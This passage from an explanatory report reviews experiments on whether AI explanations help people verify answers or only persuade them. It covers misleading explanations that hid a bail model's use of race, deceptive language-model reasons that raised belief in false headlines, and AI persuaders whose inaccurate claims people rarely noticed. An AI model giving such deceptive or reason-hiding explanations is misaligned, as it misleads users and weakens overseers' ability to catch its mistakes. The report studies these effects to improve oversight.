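*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps someone make a particular decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. It compares useful explanations to solutions of certain mathematical puzzles, which take a very long time to find but can be checked quickly.

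The format of an explanation matters less than what a person can conclude from it. If an AI answers "Where was Albert Einstein born?" and highlights a sentence from a trusted source saying that he was born in Ulm, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. But when an AI calls a film review positive and highlights words of praise, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer recommended the film.

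Fok and Weld give two reasons why looking for bad reasoning in an AI's explanation often doesn't help people decide whether to accept its answer. An AI can reach a wrong answer for a sensible-looking reason, as with the film review, so the explanation doesn't arouse suspicion. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may then wrongly reject the answer. Even someone who correctly rejects a wrong answer still has to solve the problem from scratch.

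Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 tasks from published studies. In 21 of them, people given explained advice did not achieve synergy. Most of these 21 tasks used explanations that scored parts of the input. Three more tasks showed synergy, but people may have done just as well with only the AI's recommendations and confidence. Fok and Weld judged that the explanations in none of these 24 tasks allowed verification, while those in the other five did. They count all five as cases of synergy.

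This pattern is less decisive than it looks because the results had already been published when Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification. Knowing that an explanation had helped may have made it seem easier to verify. Fok and Weld also count a trivia experiment as showing synergy, but Bansal and colleagues list it as showing none because the AI outperformed top players. Weld co-wrote both papers.

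Synergy can also arise without verification. Fok and Weld's five successes include a study by Bowman and colleagues in which people questioned a language model before answering. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed that study's data on factual questions. People who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right than those who didn't. Participants could have outperformed the model just by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to it otherwise. This doesn't overturn Fok and Weld's classification, because the success they count came from a different set of questions, about long texts.

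The experiments with reviews, meals and mazes mostly fit the argument. Highlighted words cannot settle whether a review is positive, and checking an argument for an answer to a logic question may take as long as solving the question. People could check a highlighted path in mazes of any size, but it reduced overreliance only where it saved a lot of work, so being able to verify an answer isn't enough to reduce overreliance.

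The meals are a harder case for Fok and Weld's claim. Whenever the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so its list of ingredients left that one out. Participants should have been able to notice the omission fairly easily by comparing the list with the photograph, but most did not. Fok and Weld allow that verification is a matter of degree and that motivation matters, but these allowances make their claim harder to test, because whenever people fail to use an explanation, one can say that checking it was too much trouble.

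They also criticise the usual way of measuring overreliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, a person who isn't sure of the answer should follow the AI, even though this will count as overreliance on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong. They propose judging people by whether they rely on whichever of the two is more likely to be right. This standard is sensible but hard to apply when nobody knows how likely the person and the AI are to be right in a given case.

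Their argument covers only single decisions, and they think explanations may be more useful for debugging and auditing models. A heat map that highlights a hospital's tag on an X-ray doesn't show a doctor whether the patient has pneumonia, but it could still give the hospital a reason not to buy the model. The weak results from experiments on advice are therefore not direct evidence about whether explanations help people choose a model before using it.

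### Advice from language models

Language models can search for evidence as well as write reasons, so researchers can compare material that people can check with arguments that people can only judge by how convincing they seem. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) made this comparison at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

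The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%. Using people's votes for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This combination achieved synergy without explanations because people decided only the cases where they had an advantage.

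The researchers then compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, using an average of 72 people for each. On the 280 difficult sentences, only one kind significantly improved people's accuracy. It showed them the search results and the quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or its verdict.

When the AI had judged a sentence correctly, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI had judged it wrongly, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong. In the formula, the evidence raised a without raising w, while the full explanation raised both.

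This is some of the best support for the verification argument, because everyone did the same task with the same AI. A quotation lets people check a claim themselves, even though it doesn't show how the AI reached its verdict. The AI's reasoning seems to have persuaded people more than it helped them check the claim.

The benefit of the evidence was small, and a p-value of 0.023 is not very strong when comparing nine kinds of assistance. A further round with 264 people used only the evidence and found similar accuracy. Combining their majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with the earlier 89.3% for people without help. But some of the 264 had practised the task in earlier rounds, which may account for part of the gain.

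Practice clearly mattered. In a later round, people without assistance were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Seeing the evidence no longer helped people on the difficult sentences, and the full output of reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than people without help. An experiment with beginners can therefore mislead us about how assistance will work for people who do the job every day.

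Showing people arguments for both sides is another way to avoid one-sided persuasion. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them discuss each question with GPT-4, which participants knew was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. These arguments improved accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong but not overall, much like the forcing designs in the meal experiment.

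A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows that access to evidence is not always enough for people to catch a model's mistakes. Participants read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Unlike participants in the Google DeepMind experiment, they saw the AI's answer before any evidence, which may have led them to look for support for it.

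Experienced people can do better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems built by competition entrants. On one type of question, teams first gave their own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, and made a final choice. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. They replaced a right answer with a wrong suggestion in only 1.7% of cases and missed a chance to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9%.

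Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question, which a knowledgeable player can check. But the explanations came from different AI systems and the researchers did not assign them at random, so better systems may have cited clues more often. Players also tended to trust explanations with features that did not predict whether the AI was right, such as quotations. The question writers had chosen subjects where people and AI had different weaknesses, which made synergy easier to achieve than in most jobs.

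### Pooled results

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combine the results of experiments in which people worked with generative AI, such as language models and image generators. Their similar meta-analysis from 2024 covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Both meta-analyses report effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual scores. An effect of 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

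| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Person with AI compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the 2024 analysis, though, the combination usually beat both the person and the AI when people were better than the AI, and losses were concentrated in decisions while creative tasks showed gains.

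The 2026 analysis draws on 420 papers, but the figure for synergy comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not measure how well the AI did alone. Those 54 experiments may differ from the rest. For augmentation, small experiments tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

The 2026 analysis also found more augmentation in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Bansal and colleagues found that explanations added nothing, but they compared people who saw explained advice with people who saw the same advice unexplained, while the meta-analysis compared different experiments. Those with explanations may also have had better AI, easier tasks or less skilled participants. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. The result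 would remain significant after a simple correction for 25 comparisons, so chance is a smaller worry than these other differences.

AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, including whether each experiment used explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, as what they call a sanity check. A second AI agent, from a different company, checked another 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring about the main figures, but the researchers say larger independent checks are still needed, including checks of how the agents classified the experiments.

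Even if the link between explanations and augmentation is real, it could arise entirely because explanations persuade people to accept more of the AI's advice. The same analysis found that people gained more from AI when it was better than they were, which is when accepting more of its advice helps most. To test whether explanations also help people tell right advice from wrong, researchers would need to report how often people accepted each kind, with and without an explanation.

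## Experiments with misleading and persuasive explanations

Researchers can test whether explanations persuade people by keeping a model or its answer the same and changing only the explanation. If people then trust the model more, the explanation must be the cause. This can be appropriate, because a good explanation ought to change people's minds, but it should convince them more often when the model is right than when it is wrong.

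Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, so the odds that any one answer is right are 4 to 1. If people find 90% of the explanations for right answers convincing, but only 45% of those for wrong answers, a convincing explanation should double the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. In general,

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers explained convincingly / share of wrong answers explained convincingly)

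If the explanations for wrong answers are as convincing as those for right ones, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Reading such an explanation gives people no information about whether the answer is right, even if it makes them more confident.

### Hiding a model's use of race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied a model that predicted which defendants would flee or commit a new crime if released on bail. They first asked 47 law students with at least some familiarity with bail decisions which features such a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the model to consider whether a defendant had been in jail before or had missed a court date.

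The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. The model was a set of if-then rules that people could read directly. Its accuracy on test data was about 83%.

They also produced three explanations of the model, each another set of if-then rules. A program searched for short rules that gave the same answers as the model. To make an explanation misleading, the researchers removed every candidate rule that mentioned race or gender and rewarded the program for including the features the students wanted. All three explanations matched the model's answer in 97% to 99% of cases, a measure known as fidelity.

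An explanation can leave out race and still match the model because other features, such as postcode, are often correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove an upper bound on how often the best such explanation disagrees with the model. For example, suppose the best possible explanation disagrees with the original model in 1% of cases, and the best model that avoids race and gender disagrees with the original in 2%. If this second model is as easy to explain without those features as with them, some explanation that omits race and gender disagrees with the original model in at most 1% + 2 × 2% = 5% of cases.

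Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
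| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the rates are imprecise. The 88% can't be quite right, because the other rates imply that this group had ten students, and 88% of ten isn't a whole number. But the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be due to chance.

In this report's terms, the hit rate was about 91% among students who saw the model's rules and about 12% among those who saw the third explanation. Nearly all the students rejected the model when they could see that it used race, so carelessness doesn't explain the low rate. The misleading explanations left out the information the students needed. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the students couldn't tell from that warning what was missing.

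In the experiment, the third explanation predicted the model's answers almost perfectly but gave the wrong reasons for them. This shows that an explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. A company could use such an explanation to sell a model that customers would otherwise reject.

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question the model, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. When they tried this with six more students, only one would have deployed the model. The result is promising, but the group was very small, and the approach depends on people knowing what to ask about.

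### Explanations with no content

An explanation can also be empty, as when a program recommends a meal "because our system found it suitable for you". Psychologists call such explanations "placebic", after the placebo in a drug trial. They are a useful control because they separate the effect of getting any explanation at all from the effect of its content.

Eiband and colleagues (2019) studied how placebic explanations affect trust in intelligent systems. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites that work and two older psychology studies as evidence that even poor explanations can change what people do and believe. People in Kaur and colleagues' survey rated the model about as ready to deploy when the charts had rearranged feature names as when they did not, which also supports this claim.

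But an explanation doesn't always persuade people to trust a model. The law students who saw an explanation that mentioned race were about as unwilling to deploy the model as those who saw its actual rules. People seem to notice the content of an explanation when it includes something they already object to, which is less likely with a chart of unfamiliar features.

### Wrong reasons from language models

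A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested how well people cope with such arguments. They asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims, which were meant to fool readers.

The explanations came from GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. It received ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and wrote a short paragraph with a verdict and reasons. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. One group of workers saw this paragraph, another saw the passages, and a third saw only the claim. A fourth group saw arguments for both answers, and a fifth saw the passages and the paragraph together.

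Judged by overall accuracy and speed, the explanations look more useful than the passages. Workers who saw the explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw the passages and 59% for those who saw only the claim. With explanations, workers also took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

The results look different when split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right. Each claim had only two possible answers, so the accuracy figures also show how often workers' answers matched ChatGPT's, even for workers who never saw its verdict.

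| What workers saw | Agreed when ChatGPT was right | Agreed when ChatGPT was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| Passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 44% | 29 points |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 points |

Workers agreed with right verdicts more often than with wrong ones, so the explanations did more than persuade. But the gap was larger for workers who read the passages and decided for themselves. Each group had only 16 people, and each person saw about four wrong explanations, so the middle column is particularly uncertain.

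The most common reason workers rejected a wrong explanation was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so their wrong explanations may be harder to catch.

This experiment had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so it can't show how much the reasons added. Danry and colleagues made that comparison using GPT-3, an even older model. Their 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason. About half of the verdicts were wrong. The researchers had chosen the better-written reasons.

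The researchers report that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The reported drops for true headlines may be too large. They look like interaction terms from the regression, which measure how the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. If so, the actual drops were about 1.0 and 0.4 points.

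Either way, the reasons made wrong verdicts more convincing. Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. This is weaker evidence that deception is more persuasive, because many people's first ratings may already have been close to the truth, leaving honest explanations less to change.

The trivia results need more caution because at least one item seems to have the wrong label. The paper treats the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange.

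People paid some attention to the logic of the explanations. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive reason would not have supported the verdict even if true, but there was no clear effect for true headlines. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, also reports that people found invalid explanations less credible. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were not clearly less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation.

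Jain and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of disinformation by Schmitt and colleagues (2024). Written explanations could make non-experts more accurate, but they led to blind trust when the AI was wrong.

In Jain and colleagues' own fact-checking experiment, which used a more recent system, the full output of evidence, reasoning and verdict significantly reduced people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the verdict alone did not. This suggests that the reasoning added to the harm, but a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ. A verdict with only a confidence score also made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong (p = 0.042), so people can over-rely on an AI without reading any reasons.

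### How persuasive current models are

Since the experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, language models have become much better at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders with AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 18,978 text conversations. The study tested persuasion about UK policies and charitable giving, not explanations of a model's answers, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations.

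In the policy experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had helped choose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could earn bonuses for being persuasive. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

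In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised donations by about 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited its replies to about the same length and speed as the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the groups that made more checkable claims were more persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well.

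People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion. If the same holds for explanations, a detailed explanation would be about as convincing for a wrong answer as for a right one, and the fraction in the odds formula would be close to 1.

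This finding may not apply to ordinary explanations, because the researchers told the AI to persuade, whereas a developer usually asks it to explain an answer. Policy questions also have no single right answer against which a person could check an argument. But people who design explanations could still run into this problem by accident if they choose between styles by asking users which is more convincing. They may end up with longer explanations that contain more claims, whether or not those claims are true.

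Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect people who make decisions with a model's advice, because they usually act on it straight away.

### Arguments for both sides

Showing arguments for both answers might keep one-sided arguments from persuading people too much. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's original explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the explanation was right. Since ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 69%, compared with 74% for the one-sided explanations.

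The benefit also depended partly on ChatGPT's weaknesses. Sometimes it couldn't argue for the wrong answer, so both arguments reached the same conclusion. Workers gave this as their reason in about 27% of cases. A model that argues well for either side wouldn't provide this clue.

In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers made people less willing to follow the model. Someone who started out 50% confident in the model's answer would typically have ended up about 74% confident with the arguments, compared with 83% without them.

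The drop did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so the arguments made people more sceptical in general without clearly helping them recognise mistakes. People who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate on average. They did help when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

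Jain and colleagues tried the same idea with their AI fact-checker, showing people one full output that argued a sentence was accurate and another that argued it wasn't. This removed both the harm when the AI was wrong and the benefit when it was right. They suggest people may have ignored the two outputs.

### Sources and reasons for doubt

Showing people sources worked better than showing them model outputs. When ChatGPT was wrong, Si and colleagues' workers were right 54% of the time if they saw only the passages, compared with 35% if they saw only its explanation. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, people also did significantly better with evidence alone than with the two opposing outputs (p = 0.003).

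Adding sources to an explanation is another remedy, but it may not work as well. Si and colleagues showed one group of workers both the passages and an explanation that cited them. When the explanation was wrong, these workers were right 43% of the time. That is not significantly better than those who saw only the explanation, and it is lower than the 54% for those who saw only the passages. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages, but the explanation may have influenced how they read them.

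The ten passages included all the evidence needed for only 81.5% of the claims, and workers who relied on the passages did worse on the rest. Reading them took two and a half times as long as reading an explanation, so many people would probably skip them in everyday use.

A third remedy is to give people reasons to doubt the AI. Jain and colleagues warned everyone who had help from the AI that its summary and evidence could be misleading. Some people also saw its confidence, given as low, medium or high with a percentage. People still relied too much on the full explanation, which made them significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong, whether or not they saw its confidence.

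The warnings may still have helped somewhat, but the experiments couldn't measure their effect because every group that saw the AI's output also saw the warnings. The warnings were also very general. A note that a particular quotation doesn't support the conclusion would give people something to check, but none of these experiments tested that. Bansal and colleagues came closest with adaptive explanations, which added the case for a second answer when the AI was unsure, but these did not significantly improve accuracy.

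Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. They didn't test any such training, though their results give some reason to expect it to help. But it wouldn't protect people from a valid argument based on a false claim, such as an invented fact about a news story.

### When the model is usually right

Some of these results can also support a more favourable view of persuasion. If a model is usually right, an explanation that makes people follow the model more often will usually improve their decisions. Campagner and colleagues call it "beneficial over-reliance" when a person replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one. They also find that people and AI together can outperform either alone, even when people are biased towards the AI, provided their mistakes tend to differ.

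The figures from Si and colleagues show how accurate a model has to be for this argument to work. Let p be the chance that the model is right. The explanations lead to better decisions than the passages if

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 70%. If the model were right 95% of the time and people behaved in the same way, they would be right 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. They would also save more than half the time. It would be strange to insist on passages in that case, unless mistakes on the remaining 5% were especially costly.

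The opposing view is that persuasion interferes with the purpose of explanations, which is to help people notice when a model is wrong. If people accept a wrong answer because it comes with a good argument, their approval is no longer an independent check. An organisation may then think someone is reviewing the model's decisions when that person is mostly repeating them.

This matters most when the model's accuracy changes. Suppose the 95% comes from a test that rewarded a shortcut, and the model is right only half the time in use. With the same rates of agreement, people's accuracy would fall from 84% to 61% with explanations, and from 78% to about 67% with passages. Explanations would then be worse than passages, and people might not notice because they would find many of the wrong answers convincing.

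The favourable view is therefore reasonable for routine decisions when someone keeps measuring the model's accuracy on the cases it handles, and when its mistakes aren't much more harmful than a person's. But in that situation it would be simpler to tell people the model's measured accuracy and let them follow it, since the explanation's persuasive effect adds little beyond that.

The argument is much weaker when people are choosing or auditing a model. They can't assume the model is usually right in use, because that is part of what they are trying to find out. High accuracy also doesn't settle every objection. The bail model was right about 83% of the time on test data, but that didn't address the concern of the students who didn't want it to use race.
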